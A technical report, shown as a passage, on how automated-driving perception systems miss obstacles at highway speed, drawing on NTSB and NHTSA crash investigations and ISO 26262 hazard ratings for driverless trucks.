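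A higher threshold also shortens the detection distance, since scores usually rise as an object gets closer. Suppose a stopped car's score rises steadily from 0.2 at 150 m to 0.8 at 70 m. With a threshold of 0.5, the system confirms the car at 110 m, and a loaded truck traveling at 60 mph can stop in time. With a threshold of 0.8, the truck hits the car at 31 mph. If the truck is traveling at 70 mph, it hits the car at about 21 mph even with the 0.5 threshold.

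A system can use different confidence thresholds for different responses. According to the NTSB, Ford's system rates its confidence from 0 to 5 and requires a 5 for automatic emergency braking, but needs less confidence to warn the driver. A high threshold for braking is easier to justify in driver assistance than in driverless operation, where no driver can step in.

### Stationary objects on radar

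Radar is good at measuring speed. It uses the Doppler effect, a shift in the frequency of the echo, to measure how quickly the distance to an object is changing. For a stationary object, this closing speed comes entirely from the vehicle's own motion, as *RaMOD* (2026) explains. It is approximately

v cos θ

where v is the vehicle's speed and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the object.

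A truck traveling at 60 mph closes on a stopped car at 60 mph, and on the road surface, the barriers and the next bridge at about the same speed. A radar with poor vertical resolution may be unable to separate a stopped car 150 m ahead from a sign at the same distance and 5 m above the radar, because their closing speeds differ by only 0.03 mph and their directions by 1.9 degrees. A car moving at 50 mph in the same direction as the truck is much easier to pick out because the truck closes on it at only 10 mph.

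Designers therefore often discount radar returns from stationary objects. One method, from *RadarTrack* (2025), compares each point's closing speed with the speed expected of a stationary object at that angle. The two never match perfectly because of noise and limited resolution, so the software has to allow a margin, and a slow-moving object may fall within it.

A cruder filter can also remove faster objects. If a truck is travelling at 60 mph and its radar covers 60 degrees to each side, stationary objects have closing speeds of 30 to 60 mph. A filter that removes everything in that range also removes a lorry climbing a hill ahead at 20 mph, because the truck is closing on it at 40 mph. *RaMOD* notes that this side effect applies to a small share of moving objects, mainly much slower road users ahead.

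According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, does not slow for stationary vehicles when the Ford is travelling above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the limit at 62 mph. Both attribute this design choice to false detections at long range. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never recorded the vehicle as moving. Above the limit, the system can therefore still respond to a car it tracked braking to a halt, but not to one that had already stopped when it came into range. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function without that speed limit.

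This is a driver-assistance design. Many driverless trucks also use lidar, which measures the position and shape of both moving and stationary objects.

### When sensors disagree

Fusion means combining the results of several sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles, and their errors are independent. A system that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle misses 19% of obstacles. A system that brakes when either sensor reports one misses only 1%, but it also brakes for the false detections of both. Real errors are rarely independent, because distance and bad weather can affect several sensors at once, so the real miss rate is usually higher than 1%.

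Ford's emergency braking relies on both camera and radar. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the late detection of the stopped car probably came from the radar alone, which may not have been enough to trigger braking. A fixed order of priority among sensors can also keep a vehicle from responding to an object that one of them has detected. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a vehicle that trusts its cameras over its lidar and so ignores a pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

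More sensors can still help if the fusion software uses them well. *CLOCs-R* (2026), for example, adds radar to a camera and lidar system because researchers expect radar to help most at long range. It reports results for each distance band up to 200 m.

Engineers can identify a fusion miss by comparing each sensor's log with the combined object list. One sensor's log shows a clear detection, but the combined list omits the object or gives it low confidence. If the vehicle saved only the combined list, engineers can't tell a fusion miss from a sensing failure. Sensors are more likely to disagree at high speed, because the system has to decide at distances where one sensor may detect an object well before another.

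### Confirming and tracking an object

A single detection may be noise, so the tracking software usually waits until an object appears in several frames. If a false detection has a 1% chance of appearing in each frame, independently of the others, three in a row have a chance of one in a million. Real objects have to pass the same test. If the detector finds an object in each frame with probability p, the average number of frames needed for k detections in a row is

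(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

A system that requires three detections in a row to confirm an object takes 3.7 frames on average if the detector finds the object 90% of the time. At ten frames per second and 60 mph, the truck travels 10 m in that time. If the detector finds the object half the time, confirmation takes 14 frames on average, or about 38 m of travel. Detection is least reliable at long range, so confirmation takes longest for the objects that a fast vehicle most needs to confirm early. Designers can shorten the wait by requiring, for example, only three detections out of five, but the system will then confirm more false detections.

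Tracking at highway range is still weak. The best of three trackers that Ghilotti and colleagues tested recovered only 21.5% of the labelled objects, partly because the detections it received were poor.

A changing label can also disrupt the predicted path, because software often predicts that cars will follow lanes but that pedestrians may cross them. The disruption is worse if the tracker discards an object's past positions whenever its label changes, because the software then cannot calculate the object's sideways speed. For example, a pedestrian 5 m from the truck's lane who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s will reach the lane in 3.6 seconds, while the truck travels 96 m. If the label changes every second, the system may treat the pedestrian as standing still that whole time. According to NTSB findings quoted in Streetsblog SF (2019), repeated label changes left the system unable to predict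 the pedestrian's path correctly in the Tempe crash.

In recorded data, a tracking failure appears as an object that disappears and reappears, changes its identity number or label, or has a predicted path that changes suddenly. Engineers have to check what each entry means. Ford's log, for example, shows "moving" by default when no vehicle is within 150 m, so that value alone doesn't mean the system detected anything.

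### Objects the planner dismisses

The planner can ignore an object that the perception system has reported. It may calculate that the object is outside the vehicle's path, or treat it as harmless, as in the Waymo recall, where the software gave a utility pole a low damage score.

Small errors matter more at long range. At 150 m, an error of 0.7 degrees in an object's direction shifts its estimated position sideways by 1.8 m, half the width of a 12-foot lane. Curves cause a similar problem. On a gentle curve with a radius of 1,750 m, the lane 150 m ahead is 6.4 m to the side of a straight line from the vehicle, compared with 1 m at 60 m. A planner with a slightly wrong estimate of the curve could place a stopped car in the next lane until the vehicle is too close to stop.

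*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) tested errors of this kind by altering what the planner received in 9,661 simulated drives and comparing the results with 8,695 unaltered drives. Missed objects increased the odds of a collision, as did errors in direction, late reports and reports of objects that weren't there. The simulated vehicles were crossing an intersection without traffic lights, so the effects may differ in size on highways.

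This kind of miss can happen even with perfect perception. PlanT 2.0, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*, is a learned planner that gets the exact position of every object from the simulator. It steered around roadworks every time when they had cones, but failed every time when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the large warning sign.

The log of a planning failure contains the object, often with the right label and position, but the planned speed and path don't change.

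### Systems that learn to drive end to end

The stages above describe a system with separate programs for detecting, tracking and planning. An end-to-end system uses a single model that learns from examples of driving to turn sensor data into a path. In principle, an object can change the path without being labeled, so an incomplete list of object classes should matter less.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested six such models and PlanT 2.0 in altered scenes, and the success rate across all seven fell by an average of 22.8%. Large, clearly visible obstacles of an unfamiliar kind were among the hardest cases. On these, the four best models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 on a measure that combines driving quality with success rate. One of these models, TransFuser++, uses both lidar and a camera. In one example, the obstacle was obvious in the lidar data, but the model did not detect it.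 The model also failed to stop for a wall with a picture of a road on it, although lidar measures distance and is not affected by the picture.

The models did better when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, with an average drop of 7.2%. A rule-based program with exact knowledge of the scene completed 95% of the changed routes, which shows that they were solvable. But the tests were run in a simulator on routes averaging 219 m, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

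End-to-end systems also make a miss harder to trace. Many report detected objects alongside the planned path, but the path may not depend on those detections. TransFuser++ sometimes reported a parked car at the wrong angle and still steered around it. On a blocked road, it reported a vehicle correctly but planned to continue at full speed. There may also be no single confidence threshold for engineers to adjust. They can instead change one thing in a scene and run it again, as in the paired routes, to see what affects the driving.

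Long range is also a problem for end-to-end models. Ghilotti and colleagues extended one such model, UniAD, to cover an area of 250 by 250 m. To stay within memory limits, they used a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 1.25 m wide. The 0.3 m crate would cover about 6% of one cell's area. By its third step, the model's planned path was already off by 1.7 m on average, almost half a lane.

Other tests have found that models with good average scores can still fail dangerously. *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports that two end-to-end models struggled with narrowed lanes in roadworks and responded unsafely to pedestrians who stepped out late. According to *DriveSafer* (2026), even the best models have catastrophic failures that simple rule-based planners easily avoid. Its method, which adds safety guidance, had 48% fewer such failures than a leading model on one benchmark.

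## What crash investigations found

After a crash, investigators try to find where the chain from sensors to brakes failed. They build a single timeline of when the object came into view, when the perception system detected it, what braking and steering the software commanded, and what the vehicle and driver did.

Investigators need several records to reconstruct a crash. They use the shape of the road, the lighting and the positions of other vehicles to work out when an attentive driver could have seen the object. Only the vehicle's own logs show when it detected the object. The airbag control module stores speed, braking and steering data for the last few seconds before the crash, which investigators check against tyre marks and crash damage. Some newer cars also have a camera that records where the driver was looking.

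The NTSB applied this method at highway speed in its report on the two 2024 BlueCruise crashes. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode, with the driver still responsible for watching the road. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle, so only automatic emergency braking or the driver could prevent a collision.

### Philadelphia: a stopped car registered at 0.4 seconds

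On 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., a Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

The Ford's BlueCruise module saved a reading every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds. The NTSB combined these readings with the other evidence:

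| Time before impact | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 26 s | The car alerts the driver to look at the road |
| About 5 s | The Elantra comes into view, unless traffic hides it |
| 2.0–1.8 s | Camera and radar together report a moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right |
| 1.6–0.6 s | They report no vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | They report a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2–0 s | The software requests a collision warning, but no braking |

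The five seconds are based on the sight line, which was at least 524 feet (160 m) given the road's curve and crest. With the 0.5-second delay and 8 m/s² braking assumed earlier for a car, the Ford needed about 80 m to stop, so the system had to confirm the Elantra at least 2.5 seconds before impact to stop in time. It registered the Elantra at 15 m, when even instant full braking would have left an impact speed of about 63 mph.

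The Ford may actually have had a clear view of the Elantra for less than five seconds. The moving vehicle in the log was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars, and it could have hidden the Elantra from the Ford until late. The log begins when the Ford is about 64 m from the Elantra, already too close to stop in time. It therefore doesn't show when the Genesis changed lanes, or whether the system had briefly detected the Elantra earlier and then lost it.

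A camera image from one second before the crash shows the stopped car about 100 feet ahead and the apparent shape of a person on its left. The module recorded no blockage of the camera, yet the camera software reported no threat. In the last second, at least, the software failed to recognise a danger that the camera had captured. This fits the NTSB's view that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar alone. Nobody knows whether the late warning reached the driver, because the module records only the request for a warning.

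The car's driver-monitoring camera logged the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But the one image it saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object that resembled a phone. To test whether the system could have misclassified her gaze, investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as on the road every time.

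The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. It found that the probable cause was her failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation.

Speed also contributed. At 45 mph the driver would have had a clear view for up to 7.9 seconds, and the car could have stopped in about 35 m. The lower speed would not have prevented the crash by itself, since a car that confirmed the Elantra at 15 m would still have hit it at about 40 mph. The NTSB expected the system to do better than that at 45 mph, because the same model had performed well in tests near that speed. It also criticised Ford for not linking BlueCruise to the car's speed-limit function, which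 drivers could leave off or set to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

### San Antonio: a clear view for 1,300 feet

In the San Antonio crash, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 10, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet (396 m). At 74.7 mph, the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover that distance. Under the same braking assumptions, it could have stopped in less than a quarter of the 1,300 feet.

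Whether the Honda had its lights on matters for both the driver and the camera. Neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered seeing any lights on. But police video showed a hazard light flashing after the crash, and in the laboratory the NTSB found a stretched filament in one of the rear bulbs. A filament stretches when it is jolted while hot, so that bulb was lit on impact.

The witness had been driving ahead of the Ford and had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. She estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds after her lane change. The NTSB concluded that her car had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford. In the Philadelphia crash, a blocked view remains a possible explanation.

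Investigators have no detection timeline for this crash because the BlueCruise module saved no data. Ford suggested that the impact had cut the power needed to store it, but the Ford's hazard lights were working when police arrived. Data from two other modules show that emergency braking was enabled, but the software never requested it. Investigators therefore know that the system missed the Honda, but not whether the radar registered it, the camera software recognised it, or the system later discarded the detection.

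The record of the driver is much better. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen, and in the last five seconds he looked back and forth between it and the road:

| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

During the longest look at the screen, the car travelled about 53 m. Ford's system alerted the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore classified the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

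He told Ford afterwards that he had definitely been paying attention. He told the police about the Honda: "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB gave the probable cause as distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The agency could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, which may have been the reason.

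### The manufacturers' explanations

Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions, with high speed and darkness among the reasons. It did not say that anything had broken, and it said its way of balancing missed objects against false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

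The NTSB largely accepted the technical point, concluding that both crashes were probably beyond what the Mach-E's system could do. When Ford built these cars, the US government's safety-rating program and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and the European program tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E had done well in all three sets of tests.

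The owner's manual said the system could detect vehicles ahead at any speed up to the car's maximum. It warned of weaker performance at night but did not mention any difficulty with stationary vehicles. Ford's explanation accounts for the missing brake request, but it also means the company was relying on the driver to handle a known weakness while selling a hands-free mode that worked at up to 80 mph.

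According to *Jeremy Banner Trusted Tesla's Autopilot Too Much*, a Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove at 69 mph under a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Neither the collision warning nor emergency braking activated. The driver had switched on automatic steering about ten seconds earlier. Tesla gave a similar explanation for this crash, saying that it had not designed these functions for crossing traffic. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot, and criticised Tesla for letting drivers use the system in conditions it was not meant for.

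In all three crashes, the perception system failed and the person who was supposed to compensate was not watching. Driver assistance depends on those two failures being unlikely to coincide, but they become more likely to coincide if drivers look away because the system usually works. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers spent more time on other activities, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, when such a system was on.

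### Tempe: a pedestrian detected in time

The Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 happened at a lower speed, but its detection record is more complete than Ford's. The test vehicle's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. At roughly 44 mph, that put her about 110 m away. Even with Uber's cap on braking and the same half-second delay, the SUV could have stopped in about 38 m.

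The software lost most of that time because it kept relabelling her, which discarded the positions it needed to work out her path. When it finally predicted that she would be in the SUV's way, she was about 24 m ahead and 1.2 seconds were left. Uber's system then held off hard braking for one second, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

According to the NTSB, Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators contributed. Uber later removed the one-second hold and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

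In Tempe, Uber's system detected the pedestrian several seconds before impact, while in Philadelphia the first recorded detection came too late to avoid the crash. Both cases count as missed objects, but they need different fixes, since better sensors would have done little to prevent the Tempe crash.

### San Francisco: grave harm at walking pace

Koopman and Widen describe a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a robotaxi owned by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, lost track of her and then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

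A curve that relates impact speed to injury would predict little harm to a pedestrian at 7 mph. Such curves describe a single impact, but here the vehicle started moving again with a person trapped beneath it. The vehicle was driverless, so nobody in the car could hear or see that something was wrong.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. Its first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the worst part of the crash, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. Much of the public data on automated vehicles comes from reports that the companies write themselves.

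### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Two federal inquiries concern driver-assistance systems that may repeatedly miss vehicles ahead. The larger one covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver-assistance system, and which relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is not clear enough.

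NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The agency also found further crashes in similar conditions through Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) listed six more incidents it intended to examine.

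In these cases, the cameras may not show the vehicle ahead, and the software may not detect that the cameras have become unreliable. The second failure is worse for the driver, who gets no reason to take over.

Tesla has changed the software that checks visibility. It began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has said a new way of processing camera signals removes the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

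The inquiry was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long after the first sign of poor visibility it alerts the driver. With those figures, NHTSA could compare detection distance with stopping distance in each condition. It also asked for the speed at impact in each crash, monthly mileage in each driving mode, and everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's published summary gives no speeds or detection times for the nine crashes, so outsiders cannot reconstruct them as they can the crash in Philadelphia.

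### Stopped vehicles and openpilot

The second inquiry concerns comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that owners install in their existing cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers and controls speed. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of eleven others. The inquiry covers an estimated 30,000 devices.

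In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seat. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). NHTSA must first establish what combination of hardware and software was running in each crash because, unlike with a factory-fitted system, investigators don't know from the start which software was installed. It must also establish whether a fault lies in the original program or in someone's changes to it.

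Comma.ai did not respond to requests for comment on the inquiry. The company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control, and that the system has limits when hard braking is needed. It also requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times. Lambert notes that NHTSA quotes the company's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have".

The evaluation is in its first stage, and NHTSA has not found a defect. The agency has confirmed that openpilot was on in several of the five crashes. Its early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. This could mean that the perception system missed them or that the planner failed to act on them.

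### The overturned truck on Interstate 75

At about 3:54 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a box truck drifted off Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, came back onto the road and overturned across two southbound lanes. A passing driver stopped to help, and a Tesla then hit him and the underside of the truck. He and two of the Tesla's passengers died, according to WGCU's *Three Naples men fatally hurt in I-75 crash Sunday* (2026).

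Tesla's filing with NHTSA lists the automation status as "Verified Engaged" and the pre-crash speed as 71 mph. According to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which relays Electrek's account of the filing, this status means Tesla confirmed from the car's data that Autopilot or FSD had been on. The public version does not show which system was on because Tesla withheld the software version and crash description as confidential business information. The speed may have been recorded some time before the impact.

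The cause of the crash is not established. An overturned truck is the kind of unfamiliar object that a detector may fail to recognise, but the evidence does not yet support that explanation. The reporting rule applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and a car at 71 mph covers about 950 m in that time. The filing therefore does not establish that the system was still driving at impact. The public accounts also leave out how long the truck had been lying there, how far away it was visible, whether the software detected it, and what the driver was doing. The Florida Highway Patrol was still investigating when it gave its first account.

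### Gaps in the crash data

US law does not require carmakers to record what a driver-assistance system was doing before a crash. The required data include speed and braking. The NTSB notes that NHTSA has extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20, but the change does not add data about automation. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Investigators of the BlueCruise crashes needed Ford's help to read the recorded data, and without that help they could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

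Regulators may also never hear of a crash. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. These include any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. But a company can only report crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its cars were sending it data to evaluate BlueCruise, but the data did not include whether an airbag had inflated. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that many manufacturers use such data to develop and monitor their products.

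Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla learned of most of its crashes automatically from the cars. The NTSB concluded that differences between the systems could not explain a gap of that size, and that the database probably leaves out many crashes.

Tesla's own figures have gaps too. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In the FSD inquiry, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The report on the Interstate 75 crash appeared among the filings for September 2026, more than three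 months after the crash. Electrek counted 264 Tesla reports for that September, the highest monthly total in its count, but late reports arriving together can raise the total without any rise in crashes.

Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate, because calculating one also requires the distance driven with the system on. The Independent's *NHTSA to investigate Florida Tesla crash that killed 2* reports that in the first ten months of reporting, Tesla had 273 crashes and about 830,000 vehicles with such systems, while Honda had 90 crashes and about 6 million vehicles. That is 33 crashes per 100,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1.5 for Honda. But the two figures would be nearly equal if Honda had learned of only one in twenty of its crashes. Tesla owners may also have driven many more miles with their systems on. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to compare manufacturers.

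Crash data also leave out misses that did no harm, such as when a driver notices a stopped car that the system has missed and brakes in time. The investigated cases therefore show how a miss can lead to a death, but not how often a miss leads to a crash.

Nearly all the highway cases involve driver assistance in cars. The evidence on higher levels of automation comes mostly from cities, such as Tempe and San Francisco. NHTSA is also examining 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that happened while Avride's automated driving system was on. Those crashes caused one injury and no deaths, and involved manoeuvres such as changing lanes.

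No published investigation appears to document a driverless heavy truck hitting an object at highway speed because its perception system missed the object. Few such trucks are in service, so the lack of a case is weak evidence of how often their systems miss things. The car crashes are still relevant because trucks also have to detect stationary objects at long range. But the crashes are less useful for predicting how a truck would perform. Many driverless trucks carry lidar, which neither the Fords nor the Teslas had, and none has a driver who could be distracted or step in.

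## Rating the hazard under the automotive safety standards

While designing a vehicle, engineers rate hazards such as a driverless truck hitting a stopped car, using a procedure in ISO 26262 called hazard analysis and risk assessment. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing.

The first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, covered only passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. In *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (2020), Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape found that truck makers already used similar methods, and expected the second edition to add trucks and buses without changing the basic procedure. The second edition, published in 2018, does cover them.

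### Defining the function and the hazard

The analysis starts with what the vehicle is supposed to do. For the truck, the function might be "brake in time to avoid hitting an obstacle in the lane". Engineers then apply guide words to the function to find ways it could go wrong:

| Guide word | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| No | Does not brake for an obstacle in its lane |
| Late | Starts braking too late to stop |
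| Less | Brakes too gently |
| Unintended | Brakes hard when nothing is there |

Each row describes the behavior of the whole vehicle. "Does not brake for an obstacle in its lane" covers a failed radar, a failed computer and a camera system that misclassifies a motorcycle as a shadow, because the people ahead suffer the same harm in each case. Raters also leave out the system's own safety mechanisms, because counting a backup radar, for example, could lower the rating used to decide whether the truck needs one.

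Engineers have to rate both the "no" and the "unintended" hazard, because changing the confidence threshold reduces one at the expense of the other.

Engineers then pair each hazard with driving situations, such as a stopped car on a highway or a worker in a freight yard. These situations can't be too detailed. A truck may meet a stopped car every month, but almost never a stopped red car on a wet road at dusk. Splitting the first situation into hundreds like the second would make each one look rare. ISO 26262 forbids lowering an ASIL this way.

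### Severity, exposure and controllability

Raters give each combination of hazard and situation three classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Too unlikely to consider | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | More than 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90–99% avoid harm |
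| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

*Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021) gives numerical limits for the severity classes, based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A crash is at least S2 if the chance of an injury of level 3 or above exceeds 10%, and S3 if the chance of an injury of level 5 or 6 exceeds 10%. A crash can therefore be rated S3 even if most of the people in it survive.

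Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation. It leaves out how often the system fails there, because engineers use the ASIL to decide how rare failures have to be.

If any factor is in class 0, the hazard needs no ASIL. For all other cases ISO 26262 prints a grid, which gives the same results as adding the three class numbers:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
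| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Each step in any factor changes the result by one level, so if two teams differ by one class on all three factors, one can rate a hazard ASIL D and the other ASIL A.

Engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the truck shall brake in time for obstacles in its lane", and give the goal the hazard's ASIL. For an ASIL D goal, the target is less than one violation caused by random hardware failures per 100 million hours, or six billion miles at 60 mph. For software, the standard specifies development and test methods instead of a failure rate, so it sets no limit on how often a working detector may miss a motorcycle.

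### A stopped car at 60 mph

Suppose a driverless truck at 60 mph approaches a stopped car with people inside and does not brake. The car's velocity would change by about 57 mph, so severity is S3. Nobody is in the truck to brake, and the people in the car have only seconds to notice the truck and get away, so controllability is C3. The ASIL then depends only on exposure. The last column shows the ASIL for a truck with a driver who could normally prevent the crash.

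| Exposure | Driverless (C3) | Attentive driver (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A | QM |
| E2 | B | A |
| E3 | C | B |
| E4 | D | C |

Polinori and colleagues assessed a similar case for the US road-safety regulator. They studied platoons of partly automated trucks that follow one another closely, each with a driver. They rated an unexpected stop in traffic as S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. Without drivers, the same hazard would be ASIL C.

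A busy truck may belong in a higher exposure class than a car. A car that drives 12,000 miles a year and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane three times in that year is in class E2. A truck driving 120,000 miles a year on the same roads would meet one about 30 times, which puts it in E3. If the truck meets one on almost every trip, the hazard reaches ASIL D.

ISO 26262 also lets raters measure exposure as a share of driving time, with E2 for anything below 1%. If a truck drives 200 hours a month and spends five seconds of that approaching one stopped car, the share is 0.0007%. The hazard would be rated ASIL B at most by time, and ASIL C by frequency. Frequency suits this hazard better, because a detector that cannot recognise the car has that weakness in every encounter.

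### The same miss in a yard

At 3 mph the same truck could stop in less than a metre. If it fails to detect a stopped car and hits it, the collision changes the car's velocity by less than 3 mph and may only dent a bumper. The ratings below are illustrative and assume that the truck passes cars and workers on almost every trip, but that someone is between the truck and a loading dock only about once a month.

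| What the truck fails to brake for | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied car, damage only | S0, E4, C3 | No ASIL |
| Occupied car, some risk of whiplash | S1, E4, C2 | ASIL A |
| Worker who can see the truck and step aside | S3, E4, C1 | ASIL B |
| Worker with their back turned, in front of a loading dock | S3, E3, C3 | ASIL C |

At low speed, the collision with the car is almost harmless, but a truck moving at walking pace can still crush a person. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco caused severe injuries at no more than 7 mph. A safety goal takes the strictest ASIL among the hazards it covers, so the goal for the yard gets a low rating only if the operator keeps people out of the truck's way.

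### Controllability without a driver

Controllability reflects what people can do to avoid harm after something goes wrong. In an ordinary truck, a driver who notices that the automation has not reacted can brake. In *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, Mohan (2018) notes that automation removes the driver, whom manufacturers usually rely on to handle unexpected failures. Other road users' reactions still count, but the occupants of a stopped car can do little to avoid a truck approaching at highway speed.

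A driver on standby may not help either. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) cites an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for the handover to the driver in a Level 3 highway system. A truck at 60 mph covers 268 to 402 m in that time, so if its sensors confirm an obstacle at 150 m, it reaches the obstacle before the driver is ready.

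Even at Level 2, a C2 rating assumes that at least 90% of drivers would prevent the harm. If more than 10% would be looking at a phone or a screen when they needed to intervene, the rating should be C3. Two BlueCruise crashes can't establish how many drivers would be distracted, but they show why a team should measure this before claiming C2.

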